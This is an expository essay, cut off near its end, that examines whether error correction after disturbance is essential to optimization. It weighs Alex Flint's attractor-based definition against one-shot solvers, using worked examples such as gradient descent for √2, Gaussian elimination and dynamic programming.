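# Is error-correcting convergence toward a target a defining property of optimization?

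## What does the definition say, and what is in dispute?

Optimization, in mathematics and computing, means finding the choice that makes some quantity as large or as small as possible. Engineers also use the word for improving a physical thing or process, such as increasing the number of nails a factory makes per dollar spent. Researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence use it more broadly, for any process that steers the world into a narrow range of outcomes, but they disagree about which processes count. Dovetail, a research group working on the theory of agents, reports in *Defining optimization* that the field has no accepted formal definition of an optimizing system.

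In *The ground of optimization* (June 2020), AI alignment researcher Alex Flint proposed defining an optimizing system as one that moves toward a small set of outcomes from many starting points and gets back on course when something disturbs it. Critics soon pointed to programs that calculate the best answer in a single pass and so have no course to return to after a disturbance.

### Problems, methods, results and physical processes

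Suppose a farmer has 40 metres of fencing and wants to enclose the largest possible rectangle. If the width is w metres, the length is 20 − w, and the area is w(20 − w). The area is the objective function, which is the quantity to be maximized or minimized. The allowed choices are the widths between 0 and 20 metres. An optimization problem consists of an objective function and a set of allowed choices.

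In *Convex Optimization*, a set of university lecture slides, Boyd and Vandenberghe write the general form in much the same way, as minimizing a function f₀(x) subject to constraints on x. Maximizing an area is the same task as minimizing its negative. They define the solution as the point with the smallest value of f₀ among all those that satisfy the constraints. This definition does not involve time, a starting point or a machine.

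A method is a procedure for finding the solution. The result is what the method produces, in this case a width of 10 metres and an area of 100 square metres. In the physical process, the farmer hammers in posts until a square enclosure stands in the field. People use "optimization" for all of these, but one can occur without another. A problem can exist before anyone has a method for solving it, and a farmer who keeps shifting the posts and pacing out the area may arrive at a square without writing down a formula.

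A computer running a method is also a physical process, because its memory changes from moment to moment. Flint can therefore apply the same definition to programs and building sites.

### States, attractors and basins

The state of a marble in a round bowl is its position and velocity, which together determine what it does next. The marble's trajectory is the sequence of states it passes through. Wherever someone releases it inside the bowl, the marble rolls down, overshoots the bottom, loses energy to friction and comes to rest there.

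Dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of things that change over time according to fixed rules, has standard names for this. The marble's state of rest at the bottom of the bowl is an attractor, a set of states that nearby states move toward. The basin of attraction is the set of starting states from which the marble ends up there. A marble on the table beside the bowl is outside the basin. So is a marble near the bottom that is moving fast enough to fly over the rim, because a state includes velocity as well as position.

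An attractor can contain more than one state. A clock's pendulum settles into a regular swing, and the clock's mechanism restores that swing after a light touch, so the attractor is the whole loop of states in the swing. A frictionless pendulum with no clockwork has no such attractor, because a push leaves it swinging in a new arc forever.

A push of this kind is a perturbation, a change to a system's state from outside its normal running. A process is error-correcting if, after a perturbation of a stated kind, it still reaches the target it would otherwise have reached. The kind has to be stated because a process can recover from some perturbations and not others. The marble recovers from a nudge, but not if someone drills a hole in the bowl.

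### Methods that refine a guess and methods that do not

An iterative method stores a guess, called the current estimate, and repeatedly refines it. For the fence, one such method calculates how steeply the area rises at the current width and changes the width by a quarter of that slope. The slope is 20 − 2w, so each step replaces w with w + ¼(20 − 2w), which simplifies to w/2 + 5. A first guess of 4 leads to 7, then 8.5, 9.25 and 9.625, and each step halves the remaining distance to 10. The program stops once the steps become negligibly small. The current estimate behaves much like the marble. Its attractor is 10, and with this simple rule every starting number lies in the basin.

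A noniterative, or direct, method computes its answer in a fixed sequence of steps without refining a guess. For example, the area of the enclosure is greatest where its slope, 20 − 2w, is zero, and solving that equation gives w = 10 without producing a rougher answer first. A one-shot solver is a program that runs a noniterative method once, outputs the answer and stops.

A program can contain loops without its method being iterative in this sense. Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook way of solving several linear equations together, is the standard example of a method mistaken for an iterative one. Suppose x + y = 5 and 3x + y = 11. Subtracting three times the first equation from the second leaves −2y = −4, so y = 2, and the first equation then gives x = 3. For a thousand equations, a program does the same thing with nested loops over columns, rows and individual entries. Each pass rewrites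 the problem data, the stored numbers that define the problem, to replace the equations with simpler ones that have the same solution. If the program stops halfway, the memory holds half-simplified equations and no approximate solution.

The example, Gaussian elimination, can be used in optimization. When the objective is a quadratic function of many variables, setting all its slopes to zero produces a set of linear equations that Gaussian elimination can solve.

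### The parts of the definition

Flint calls a state of the world, or of some part of it, a configuration. His definition has four parts:

1. There is a basin of attraction, a wide set of configurations from which the system can start. Every basin has an outer rim, and Flint describes a system that crosses its own rim as dying.
2. There is a target configuration set, smaller than the basin. This requirement excludes things that merely stay as they are, such as a rock on a beach.
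3. The system tends to move from the basin to the target set under its own dynamics.
4. The tendency persists, toward the same target set, when something perturbs the system on the way.

Under the fourth part, a perturbed system may end in a different member of the target set, just as a pruned tree grows to full size in a different shape. The system only has to withstand some kinds of disturbance.

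Flint's essay doesn't specify how much smaller than the basin the target set must be. In two places he writes of a small target set and a broad basin, but his fullest statement of the definition requires only that the basin be larger. He describes a continuous range from weak optimization to strong, so he may not want a sharp threshold. He also acknowledges that no sealed system keeps to its target forever, because it eventually exhausts its power supply and decays into a uniform mixture. To address this, he suggests either assuming an outside source of power or judging the system only up to some finite time.

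Flint states the definition in words, but it is easy to write in symbols. Let B be the basin, T the target set, and φ(x, t) the configuration the system reaches at time t after starting from x. T must be a smaller set inside B, and φ(x, t) must approach T as t grows, for every x in B. If a perturbation from some stated class moves the system from x to x′, the trajectory from x′ must also approach T.

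One reviewer, commenting beneath the essay, called the last condition redundant, because the tendency has to continue as long as a perturbation leaves the system inside its basin. The reviewer is right about a single perturbation, since x′ is then just another starting point in B. In simple cases, therefore, having a basin and correcting errors are the same property. The condition does add something when perturbations keep arriving before the system has recovered from the last one, or when the description of the state leaves out a feature that the perturbation changes. For example, a record of the marble's position and velocity leaves out the shape of the bowl.

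The same reviewer observed that mathematicians already had a name for it, the attractor. Flint agrees, writing in one passage that an optimizing system is a dynamical system with one or more attractors and in another that the two ideas are very close. His examples are not always careful. He gives a satellite in orbit as an example of an attractor that forms a loop, but elsewhere in the essay he argues, consistently with his definition, that a satellite is not an optimizing system because it stays in its new orbit after a push.

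### Whole systems and three ways to measure them

The definition applies to a whole physical system, not to an "optimizer" inside it that acts on the rest. For a computer running an iterative method, Flint takes the configurations to be physical arrangements of the computer's atoms. The target set contains the arrangements in which the right memory cells hold the right answer, and the basin contains those in which a working computer is running the program. He insists on this physical description because a purely mathematical one, in which only the current estimate changes, would leave out the machinery that changes it. In Flint's view, the question of whether a particular component is "the optimizer" may have no answer, even when the whole system clearly meets the definition.

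He proposes three measures for comparing optimizing systems:

- Robustness is the number of ways in which one can disturb the system, and how severely, without changing the target set it tends toward.
- Duality is the degree to which one can separate the part that does the optimizing from the part that undergoes it. The separation is easy for a robot moving a vase and, Flint argues, impossible for a tree.
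- Retargetability is the ease with which a microscopic change can give the system a new target set while leaving it an optimizing system. A few altered memory cells might send the robot's vase to another shelf, but no comparable change would send a marble to another part of its bowl.

Robustness and retargetability conflict to some extent, because a change that retargets a system is, relative to the old target, a perturbation from which the system fails to recover.

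### The dispute

Soon after the essay appeared, John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, raised the case of a one-shot solver with Flint. The solver takes an objective function of a suitable shape, differentiates it, solves for the point where the gradient (the slope in every direction) is zero, prints that point and halts. It seems to be an optimizer because it finds the best choice, but it seems to fail Flint's definition because it keeps no current estimate that could drift away from the answer and return to it.

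The question of whether error correction is necessary for optimization is easy to confuse with whether it is sufficient, and the case raises only one of these questions. Error correction is necessary if every instance of optimization has it, and sufficient if everything that has it is an instance of optimization. Having four sides, for example, is necessary for being a square but not sufficient, since many four-sided figures are not squares.

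If the one-shot solver does optimize and does lack error correction, then error correction is not necessary for optimization. The marble is a possible counterexample to the separate claim that error correction is sufficient, because it returns to the bottom of the bowl after every nudge, yet few people would say it is optimizing anything. Dovetail's *Defining optimization* accepts the awkward result that systems with attractors are optimizers, but calls them a boring kind and agents the interesting kind.

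One can consistently answer yes to either question and no to the other. For example, one could answer no to the first using the definition in Dovetail's *Optimization*, where an optimizing system is one whose trajectory climbs a given ordering of states, from worse to better. This definition does not require recovery from disturbance. Robustness appears only later, among the measures of strength for systems that contain a distinct optimizer.

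A strict definition commits its author to answering yes to both questions. In 2020, comparing his proposal with an earlier one, Flint wrote that robustness to perturbation is the main thing he looks at in telling optimization from non-optimization. He might have avoided the commitment by using "optimizing system" only as a label for one interesting class of things, but read this way, his claim is about optimization in general, and the one-shot solver and the marble are both test cases for it.

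## Why put error correction at the centre?

Every process ends up somewhere, and an observer can always claim afterwards that that place was its target. *Defining optimization* lists this among the difficulties that any definition has to deal with. Flint's condition deals with it by requiring that the system would still reach the target after being knocked off course. If a landslide leaves a boulder on a ledge, the ledge was not its target, because the boulder would have landed elsewhere if it had started a metre to the left. Eliezer Yudkowsky's earlier measure instead rates an outcome by how unlikely it was to arise by chance.

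Several readers suggested replacing the target set with an ordering of states from worse to better. An ordering can handle goals with no endpoint, such as travelling as fast as possible. Flint worried that, for any system, someone could devise an ordering under which it moves from worse to better. Later in the exchange, he allowed that an ordering might work if it came with a measure of how tightly it constrains the outcome. He still wanted the definition to pick out systems that return to their course after a disturbance.

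Focusing on error correction is also useful in practice, because someone who knows that a system is in a basin can predict where it will end up without predicting its path or the disturbances it will meet. Flint describes people tipping the world into a basin and then letting go. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who discussed the essay with him, argued that most economically useful tasks require a robust process of this kind, because the real world is too complex and noisy for anyone to simply put the desired result in place.

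### Finding the square root of two

Flint's first example is a short program that finds √2 by minimizing (x² − 2)². This objective function is zero when x² = 2 and positive everywhere else, so it has its lowest value at √2 and also at −√2. Its slope at x is 4x(x² − 2). The program uses gradient descent, an iterative method that moves the current estimate downhill by the slope times a fixed number, the step size. With a step size of 0.05, each step replaces x with

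x − 0.05 × 4x(x² − 2) = 1.4x − 0.2x³.

From a first guess of 1.0, the estimate moves to 1.2, 1.334, 1.393 and 1.410, approaching the true value of 1.41421. Now suppose someone pauses the program after the third step and overwrites the estimate with 0.5.

| Step | Undisturbed run | Run with overwritten estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 1.200 | 1.200 |
| 2 | 1.334 | 1.334 |
| 3 | 1.393 | 1.393, overwritten with 0.500 |
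| 4 | 1.410 | 0.675 |
| 5 | 1.413 | 0.883 |
| 6 | 1.414 | 1.099 |
| 7 | 1.414 | 1.273 |
| 8 | 1.414 | 1.370 |
| 9 | 1.414 | 1.404 |
| 10 | 1.414 | 1.412 |
| 11 | 1.414 | 1.414 |

The disturbed run takes five more steps to reach 1.414. The program has no routine for detecting interference and keeps no record of earlier estimates. Each step depends only on the current value of x, so the rest of the run is the same as one that started at 0.5. Flint points out how unusual this is. If someone overwrites a variable in a web server while it handles a request, the server will probably crash or return the wrong page.

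The estimate recovers because each step shrinks a small error to about a fifth of its size. If the estimate is √2 + e, where e is the error, the formula for a step gives a new error of 0.2e − 0.6√2e² − 0.2e³. When e is small, the squared and cubed terms are negligible, which leaves about 0.2e. In the undisturbed run, the errors after steps 3, 4 and 5 are 0.0213, 0.0046 and 0.0009.

The factor of a fifth depends on the step size. *Landscapes and Gradient Descent*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, works through a similar calculation for a bowl that is steep in one direction and nearly flat in another. In each direction, a step multiplies the error by 1 − (step size × curvature), where curvature is the rate at which the slope changes. The curvature of (x² − 2)² at √2 is 16, so a step size of 0.05 gives a factor of 1 − 0.05 × 16 = 0.2. With a step size above 0.125, the factor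 falls below −1, and the same loop with the same objective no longer corrects its errors, because a step from near √2 overshoots it and lands further away than it started.

Flint wrote that a disturbed run, given time to converge fully, produces the same answer as an undisturbed one, down to the last bit. After a reader asked about the last digit, he conceded that this was a little too strong. His program stops when the slope is smaller than 10⁻⁸, but the estimate can still be wrong by about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, so two runs may disagree in the tenth decimal place.

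### How far the basin extends

Flint also wrote that the first guess can be any number whatsoever, which is wrong. With a step size of 0.05, the outcome depends on the start as follows:

- Positive starts below √7, about 2.65, reach √2.
- Negative starts above −√7 reach −√2.
- A start at zero stays there, because the slope is zero. Starts at exactly √7 or −√7 jump to zero and stay there too.
- Starts between √7 and √12 in size jump to the other side of zero, and nearly all of them end at one of the two roots. A start of 3 goes to −1.2 and then to −√2, while a start of 3.4 goes to −3.1, then 1.62, then √2.
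- Starts at exactly √12 or −√12, about 3.46 in size, alternate between those two values forever.
- Starts larger than √12 in size diverge. A start of 4 goes to −7.2, then 64.6, then about −54,000.

Flint's own program uses a much smaller step size of 0.001, which widens the basin but leaves it finite. Positive starting guesses below about 15.9 reach √2, and guesses with an absolute value above about 22.4 diverge. A guess of 100 jumps to −3,899 in one step, and a few steps later the numbers are too large for the computer to store.

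The mistake doesn't affect the definition, which requires only that the basin be larger than the target set. But the basin's limits do restrict which changes the program can recover from. If someone overwrites the estimate with −0.5, the program finds −√2, which minimizes the objective just as well as √2 but is the wrong answer for anyone who wanted the positive root. The program has recovered only if the target set includes −√2.

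If the program starts at zero, it stops at once, because the objective has a local peak there. Its answer is one of the worst in the neighbourhood, though the slightest nudge in either direction would send the program to a root.

### Building sites, valleys and trees

Flint's next example is a team of builders in a sealed chamber with food, beds, power, materials, a blueprint and a reason to build. The basin contains every arrangement with living builders and usable materials, and the target set contains the arrangements in which a house matching the blueprint is standing. If someone takes down a wall overnight, the builders put it back up the next day. If someone burns all the timber, they cannot recover. If someone swaps the blueprint, they build a different house just as reliably, so the system is retargetable but not robust to that change.

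A ball in a valley behaves like the marble in the bowl, but it may stop short if someone carves it into a cube or builds a wall across the slope. Flint then adds a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom. The ball's possible starting points and destination stay the same, but a wall no longer stops it because the robot lifts it over. Flint concludes that the valley with the robot is more robust and shows a stronger degree of optimization.

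Flint points out that the robot also brings new weaknesses. Changing a single bit in its memory might disable it, or reverse its goal so that it carries the ball to the highest point in the valley. A valley without a robot has few such weaknesses.

His example from biology is a tree in a sealed region 100 metres on each side, with fertile soil and suitable air. Nearly all arrangements of the atoms in this region form a uniform gas, and only a tiny fraction contain a living tree. The basin is the set of arrangements with a viable tree at any stage, including a seed in the ground, and the target set is those with a full-grown tree. The tree keeps growing if someone moves some soil, strips some leaves or cuts off a branch. Flint says it would even sprout a new trunk if someone cut it down at the base, which is true of many broadleaved trees but not of most pines.

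### Billiard balls and satellites

Flint contrasts these examples with moving balls on a billiard table. If someone shifts one ball by a few centimetres, its collisions change and the balls come to rest in a different arrangement. He concludes that the table is not robust in any respect and is therefore not an optimizing system.

This is too quick, because friction brings the balls to rest however they are disturbed, so the set of all motionless arrangements is a target that the table reaches from every start. Flint cannot object that this set has many members, because the tree's target set does too. If the description of the table includes the balls' velocities, the motionless states are a tiny fraction of the possible states, and the table passes his test for the same reason as the ball in the valley. It fails only if the description leaves out velocity or if the target has to specify where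 the balls stop. The definition does not specify which description to use.

A satellite is more predictable than billiard balls, since a small push changes its orbit only slightly, but Flint excludes it too because it doesn't return to its old orbit. One commenter pointed out that this depends on the choice of target and on what belongs to the system. Thin air gradually slows a satellite in low orbit, so it tends to end up as wreckage on the ground from a wide range of starting orbits. Relative to that target, it is much like the ball in the valley. Many satellites also carry thrusters to hold them in their assigned orbits. If the thrusters and their controls are part of the system, a satellite qualifies because it does return to its orbit after a push.

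### One test for programs, organisms and machines

Flint begins his essay by asking what a program solving an optimization problem has in common with a team of people building a house. He answers that both can still reach the same kind of result if someone interferes partway through. The same test applies to a tree, although nobody designed it and it has no intentions. A capped bottle of water fails the test because the cap does nothing to bring back a molecule that has escaped.

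*Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* applies Flint's definition and his measure of robustness to Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules. One of its examples is the eater, a small pattern that destroys certain moving patterns when they run into it and then regains its own shape. A reader pointed out that the eater withstands only gliders (a common type of moving pattern) that approach along a particular diagonal. As with the square-root program, the claim of robustness is correct only for a carefully stated class of disturbances.

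A second advantage is that nobody has to find the part of the system that does the optimizing. The tree's DNA is hard to single out as that part, because nearly every cell has its own copy, damaging a few copies is unlikely to affect the tree's growth, and DNA does nothing without the machinery of the cell around it. Natural selection explains how such a seed came to exist, but it is not what makes this particular tree grow. Flint compares looking for the optimizing part to asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting.

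The test also allows for degrees, and dynamical systems theory has several measures of robustness. Morr, Kuehn and Datseris (2025), in *Computing Resilience Measures in Dynamical Systems*, define the minimal critical shock as the smallest displacement from an attractor that can prevent the system from returning to it. For the square-root program with a step size of 0.05, this shock is the distance from √2 to √7, about 1.23. They also define basin stability as the probability that the system returns after a random displacement drawn from a stated distribution.

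Basin stability can't be calculated until someone specifies that distribution of disturbances, and Flint's comparison of the two valleys also depends on it. The robot helps when there are walls, but its memory can be corrupted. If walls are common and memory faults are rare, the valley with the robot is more robust, but a different mix of disturbances could make it less robust.

### Is the clause about perturbations redundant?

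Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, was the reviewer who called the clause about perturbations redundant, arguing that any attractor already meets it. Flint had wondered whether dynamical systems theory covers attractors that fix some features of a system and leave others free, and Kosoy replied that these are completely standard. If the definition is not new, the essay's value depends on its applications, and Kosoy's main complaint about those was that the essay leaves out learning.

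*Resilience of dynamical systems* (Krakovská, Kuehn and Longo, 2021) uses a standard definition of an attractor, under which every attractor recovers from a sufficiently small displacement, so Kosoy is right about a single small push. But the paper also sorts measures of resilience by the kind of disturbance, separating a change to the starting state from a continuing disturbance and from a change to the system's parameters. Kosoy's argument applies directly only to a change of state.

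Repeated disturbances can drive a system out of its basin even if it would recover from any one of them. *Quantifying resilience to recurrent ecosystem disturbances using flow-kick dynamics* (Meyer, Hoyer-Leitzel and colleagues, 2018) models a fish population that settles at 100 kilotonnes when nobody fishes it and dies out if it falls below 20. Starting from 100, it recovers from any single catch of less than 80. If boats take 12 kilotonnes every three months, the population settles into a cycle between about 73 and 85. If they take 40 kilotonnes every ten months, it collapses, although the average catch is 48 kilotonnes a year in both cases and each catch is half the 80-kilotonne limit for a single catch.

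Meyer and colleagues also compare this population with another that has the same basin and recovers at the same rate near 100 kilotonnes, but grows more slowly farther from that size. The second population can withstand less fishing. Someone who knew only the extent of the two basins couldn't tell which population was more at risk.

The square-root program has a similar weakness. Suppose the estimate has reached √2 and someone subtracts 0.2 from it after every step. It sinks toward 1.0 and goes no lower, because a step from 1.0 raises it to 1.2 and the subtraction brings it back to 1.0. When the subtractions stop, it returns to √2. If the person subtracts 0.25 instead, the twentieth subtraction takes the estimate below zero, and it then heads for −√2 even if the subtractions stop.

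*From Flows to Maps* (Yu and Wang, 2026) studies the largest persistent disturbance that an attractor can withstand without the system leaving its basin, and calls it the "intensity of attraction". For the attractor at √2, this is about 0.218 per step, the most that a single step can raise any estimate between 0 and √2. A single push would have to be 1.23, more than five times as large, to move the estimate out of the basin.

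The difference is clearest for a global attractor, which the system approaches from every possible state. The system returns to it after any single displacement, so by Kosoy's argument the clause adds nothing. Yet *Systematic Measures of Biological Networks, Part II* (2016) offers several measures of how strongly global attractors attract, on the grounds that stronger ones tend to be more stable when noise keeps disturbing the system.

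Changing the rules for how a system moves is another kind of interference. If someone raises the step size from 0.05 to 0.13 during a run, √2 is no longer an attractor, and an estimate that starts near it ends up alternating between about 1.25 and 1.53. A wall across the valley likewise gives the ball a new place to settle. Flint says the valley has the same basin and target with or without the robot, so only the clause about perturbations gives him grounds for calling one system stronger than the other.

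Kosoy could reply that his description is incomplete. Flint insists on considering the whole physical system, which would include any walls and the memory cell that holds the step size. Building a wall would then be one more displacement, and adding the robot would enlarge the basin. This reply works for any single change to something inside the system, but not for fishing boats that keep coming back. It could cover the boats only by including them in the description, and then the fishing would be part of the system's normal running and no longer a perturbation.

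Even so, the clause rarely changes which systems qualify. Flint requires recovery from only some disturbances, and a standard attractor can also withstand repeated pushes if they are small enough. The fish population therefore counts as an optimizing system even though a catch of 40 kilotonnes every ten months would destroy it. The clause matters more to Flint's claim that optimization comes in degrees, because two systems with identical basins can differ greatly in how much continuing interference they survive.

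## Do noniterative methods count as optimization in ordinary usage?

Wentworth's one-shot solver works on convex functions. A convex function is bowl-shaped, meaning that a straight line between any two points on its graph never dips below the graph. Any point where the gradient is zero is therefore a lowest point, so the program doesn't need to compare it with other candidates.

Suppose the objective function is x² + xy + y² − 5x − 4y. Its slopes are 2x + y − 5 in the x direction and x + 2y − 4 in the y direction. Both are zero at x = 2, y = 1, so the program prints that point.

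### Flint's concession

Wentworth asked Flint whether there was any argument for not calling this program an optimizer. Flint said that noniterative optimization is extremely rare in practice, but he accepted that it exists and that such methods are "definitely considered 'optimization' by any normal use of that term". He also accepted that they lack the property he had described in the square-root program, since by his account an error introduced during Gaussian elimination only grows. His definition therefore did not quite match the common meaning of "optimization".

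He kept it anyway. He wrote that he was really interested in processes that drive the world toward a target and keep doing so despite perturbations, because he thought these were central to AI and agency. He considered "optimizing system" close enough as a name for them, though perhaps not quite right.

Flint's *The ground of optimization* opens by describing an optimization algorithm, in computer science, as a program that outputs an exact or approximate solution to an optimization problem. Wentworth's solver fits that description, so the mismatch extends to Flint's own starting point.

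### Are noniterative methods rare?

Flint gave three examples to show that people seldom optimize without iterating. For linear equations, he said, Gaussian elimination is so unstable that people will most likely use the singular value decomposition (SVD) instead. The SVD breaks a table of coefficients into simpler factors, and computers calculate it iteratively. For systems of polynomial equations, people convert the problem into an eigenvalue problem, which also requires iteration. Even the quadratic formula contains a square root, which computers typically find by successive approximation. Wentworth replied that this kind of iteration solves a subproblem, not the original problem.

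Flint is wrong about linear equations. NumPy, a standard numerical library for Python, solves square systems of them by Gaussian elimination, and engineers often minimize quadratic objectives this way. NumPy does use the SVD to fit lines and curves to data, but R, a programming language for statistics, uses a direct method for this.

His argument is stronger for polynomials, because no general formula built from arithmetic and roots solves equations of the fifth degree or higher. Wentworth's solver fails on many convex functions for a similar reason. For example, eˣ + x² has a single lowest point, where eˣ + 2x = 0, but ordinary algebra cannot isolate x, so a program has to approximate the answer, about −0.352.

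Even if noniterative methods were rare, that wouldn't affect whether the word "optimization" covers them, just as going somewhere by airship is still travelling even though few people do it.

### Methods that never refine a guess

Specialists accept many noniterative methods as optimization, and some appear in introductory courses. MOSAIC's *Optimization and constraint*, part of a calculus textbook, divides a simple optimization problem into three phases: constructing the objective function, finding the input that maximizes or minimizes it, and interpreting the result. None of these phases requires a starting guess. Its example, a favourite of calculus teachers, is making the largest possible box from a piece of cardboard.

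If the cardboard is a square with 12-centimetre sides, one cuts a small square of side x from each corner and folds up the flaps. The volume is x(12 − 2x)², and its slope is 12x² − 96x + 144. By the quadratic formula, the slope is zero at x = 2 and x = 6. Cutting 6 centimetres from each corner uses up the whole sheet, so the largest volume is 128 cubic centimetres, at x = 2. A student who works this out compares two candidates without improving either.

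Economics students learn Lagrange multipliers, a method for problems with a constraint that must hold exactly. Suppose a shopper has £60 to spend on x kilos of apples at £2 each and y loaves of bread at £3 each, and wants to make the product xy as large as possible. At the best combination, an extra £1 must add the same amount, λ, to xy whether the shopper spends it on apples or bread. Otherwise the shopper could increase xy by moving money from one to the other. An extra £1 adds y/2 if spent on apples and x/3 if spent on bread, so y = 2λ and x = 3λ. Putting these into the budget 2x + 3y = 60 gives 12λ = 60, so λ = 5 and the shopper buys 15 kilos of apples and 10 loaves.

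Least squares fits a line to data by minimizing the sum of the squared vertical gaps between the line and the data points. For the points (0, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 2) and a line y = a + bx, setting the sum's derivatives with respect to a and b to zero gives two linear equations, 3a + 3b = 6 and 3a + 5b = 7. These normal equations have the solution a = 1.5, b = 0.5. Boyd and Vandenberghe present least squares as one of the basic types of optimization problem and give a formula for its solution, while noting that convex problems in general have no such formula. In their textbook, they write that one can solve a few unconstrained problems analytically but must usually turn to an iterative algorithm. They treat both analytical and iterative methods as ways of solving an optimization problem.

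Exhaustive enumeration finds the best option without calculus, by checking every one. A delivery driver who visits nine customers and returns to the depot can choose among 181,440 round trips, counting each route and its reverse as one. A program can measure them all and print the shortest. It may record the shortest route found so far, and this record improves during the run, as a current estimate would, but it doesn't affect which routes the program measures or in what order.

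Dynamic programming avoids much of this work by solving a problem in stages and reusing the results. Suppose a walker goes from a station to a village, crossing one of two bridges and then one of two passes, with these walking times in minutes:

| From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Station | North bridge | 20 |
| Station | South bridge | 40 |
| North bridge | High pass | 70 |
| North bridge | Low pass | 60 |
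| South bridge | High pass | 30 |
| South bridge | Low pass | 20 |
| High pass | Village | 10 |
| Low pass | Village | 50 |

The method works backward from the village. The quickest route to the village takes 80 minutes from the north bridge and 40 from the south bridge, in both cases over the high pass. Adding the walk from the station brings the totals to 100 minutes by the north bridge and 80 by the south bridge, so the walker should take the south bridge even though it is further from the station. Each figure is final once the program has calculated it, whereas a related method, value iteration, starts from guesses and refines them.

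Alignment researchers have also counted noniterative methods as optimization. Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019) divides optimization into selection, which tries out options and outputs one of them, and control, which steers along a single path and cannot go back. At one extreme of selection, evaluating an option takes so little computation that a program can check them all and output the best. Demski also counts a filter that accepts or rejects each option in a single pass, although he thinks its ability to optimize is limited.

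David Manheim proposed "direct solution" as a third category. His example is the early design of a rocket, when engineers may have mathematical models simple enough to solve outright for the best design. A reader replied that direct solution could stay under selection, so no new category was needed. Neither of them doubted that direct solution was a kind of optimization.

### What different fields mean by the word

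Merriam-Webster defines optimization as an act, process or methodology of making something as perfect, functional or effective as possible. It also gives a more specific sense, the mathematical procedures for doing so, such as finding the maximum of a function. Neither sense is limited to procedures that work in a particular way.

Engineers often define optimization by its aim. In *How to match the optimizer to application attributes*, written for people who run industrial processes, Rhinehart says that optimization "seeks to find the best". His examples include designing a process to minimize capital, choosing operating conditions that minimize waste and tuning a controller to respond quickly. An engineer could do some of these with a formula and others only by repeated trial.

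In operations research, the mathematical study of planning and logistics, an "optimizer" can be an entire software package, such as FICO's Xpress Optimizer. The main algorithms in such packages are iterative, but the software usually simplifies the problem by deduction first, and sometimes this is enough to solve it. Suppose a user wants to maximize 3x + 2y, where x can be at most 4 and y at most 5. Raising either variable always increases the total, and nothing else limits them. The software can therefore set both to their upper limits and report an optimum of 22 after zero iterations, and its users would not say that it had failed to optimize.

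Economists say that people and firms "maximize" without claiming that they use any particular method. In a 1953 essay, Milton Friedman argued that economists may treat firms as if they calculated the most profitable course of action, whether or not their managers calculate anything. He compared firms to the leaves on a tree, which are positioned as if each were seeking as much sunlight as it could get. This usage favours Wentworth because it depends on the result, not on how anyone reached it. But Friedman also suggested that firms that stray too far from profitable behaviour tend to go out of business, a mechanism closer to Flint's idea of a process that corrects deviations.

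Programmers use "optimization" for a change that makes software faster or smaller. Abseil (2023), a Google project that publishes C++ code and programming advice, tells engineers with an optimization "in hand" to test whether it really improves performance before they prepare it for release. Compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine instructions, make many such changes automatically. If a programmer writes 60 × 60 × 24 for the number of seconds in a day, a compiler can replace it with 86,400 so the finished program doesn't have to do the multiplication. The compiler makes this replacement in one step, although it may repeat other improvements until nothing more changes.

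Compiler writers also use "optimization" without requiring an optimum. In *Compilers*, a standard textbook, Aho, Lam, Sethi and Ullman call the term a misnomer because no compiler can guarantee that its output is the fastest possible code for the task. In 1987 Alexia Massalin described a program that looked for the shortest sequence of instructions for a task by trying every sequence in order of length. Massalin named it the superoptimizer because "optimizer" already meant a program that did not guarantee an optimum.

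Flint's best support comes from fields that deal mainly with problems no formula can solve. Nocedal and Wright's textbook *Numerical Optimization* states that optimization algorithms are iterative. But the same chapter defines optimization as minimizing or maximizing a function subject to constraints, without mentioning iteration, and a later chapter covers direct methods for linear least squares. The statement therefore describes the algorithms that occupy most of the book, not a condition that a method must meet.

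Statistical software follows a similar convention. One R package provides a common interface to several optimizers. According to its manual on RDocumentation, a user who adds a new optimizer must specify which argument holds the objective function and which holds the initial values. Wentworth's solver doesn't use initial values. R's standard function for fitting lines doesn't either, and it minimizes a sum of squares by a direct method but is not on the package's list of optimizers.

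In machine learning, an "optimizer" is usually a rule for updating a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Adam, one of the best known, uses running averages of the slope and of its square to set how far each weight changes. A program typically calls the optimizer once per training step, so the word refers to one part of an iterative process. Popular accounts also present optimization as iterative. Quanta Magazine's *Risky Giant Steps Can Solve Optimization Problems Faster* (2023), for example, compares gradient descent to feeling one's way down a mountain in the dark.

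Even this usage supports Flint only in part. Reddi, Kale and Kumar showed in 2018 that Adam can fail to reach the best answer on a simple convex problem, yet people who train neural networks still call it an optimizer. They require an optimizer to keep adjusting an estimate, but not to reach the same target after someone tampers with that estimate. Many iterative methods do recover from such tampering, but that isn't part of what these specialists mean by the word.

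Researchers who study AI risk use "optimizer" more narrowly. Demski quotes a definition that counts a system as an optimizer only if it internally searches a set of possibilities for those that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A program that checks every delivery route meets this definition, but Wentworth's solver arguably doesn't, because it computes the answer directly by algebra without scoring candidates. Some specialists would therefore agree with Flint that the solver is not an optimizer, but because it doesn't search rather than because it doesn't correct errors.

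Mathematicians, engineers and economists all count noniterative methods as optimization, so Flint was right to concede the point about ordinary usage. The main exceptions involve the noun "optimizer", which in some fields has come to mean iterative software.

### Does optimization need time?

Wentworth's biggest objection was that the definition requires time. There must be at least an initial and a final state in the same space of possible states, so that a system can move from outside the target set to inside it. Flint asked why this was a problem, and whether it was just inelegant that nobody could tell from a single moment whether optimization was happening.

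Wentworth argued that it would be very surprising if time turned out to be essential to optimization, because the original problem doesn't include it. The mathematical instruction "maximize f(x)" doesn't involve time, and neither does the everyday idea of a system that makes some quantity big.

As it stands, this argument proves too little. The question "What is 7 × 8?" doesn't involve time either, but a person takes a moment to multiply 7 by 8. Flint set out to define a physical process, and every physical process takes time, including running a one-shot solver.

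Wentworth's objection is stronger against Flint's requirement that the process have a particular history. If one program prints x = 2, y = 1 after a thousand small corrections and another prints it after a few lines of algebra, both have solved the problem equally well. Whether the first could have recovered from a disturbance makes no difference to the answer. Flint needs another reason to make recovery part of the definition, and the one he gives is that processes that can recover are the ones that matter for AI.

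### Heaps, parallel tests and constraints

To show that optimization need not involve improvement over time, Wentworth listed three examples besides the one-shot solver.

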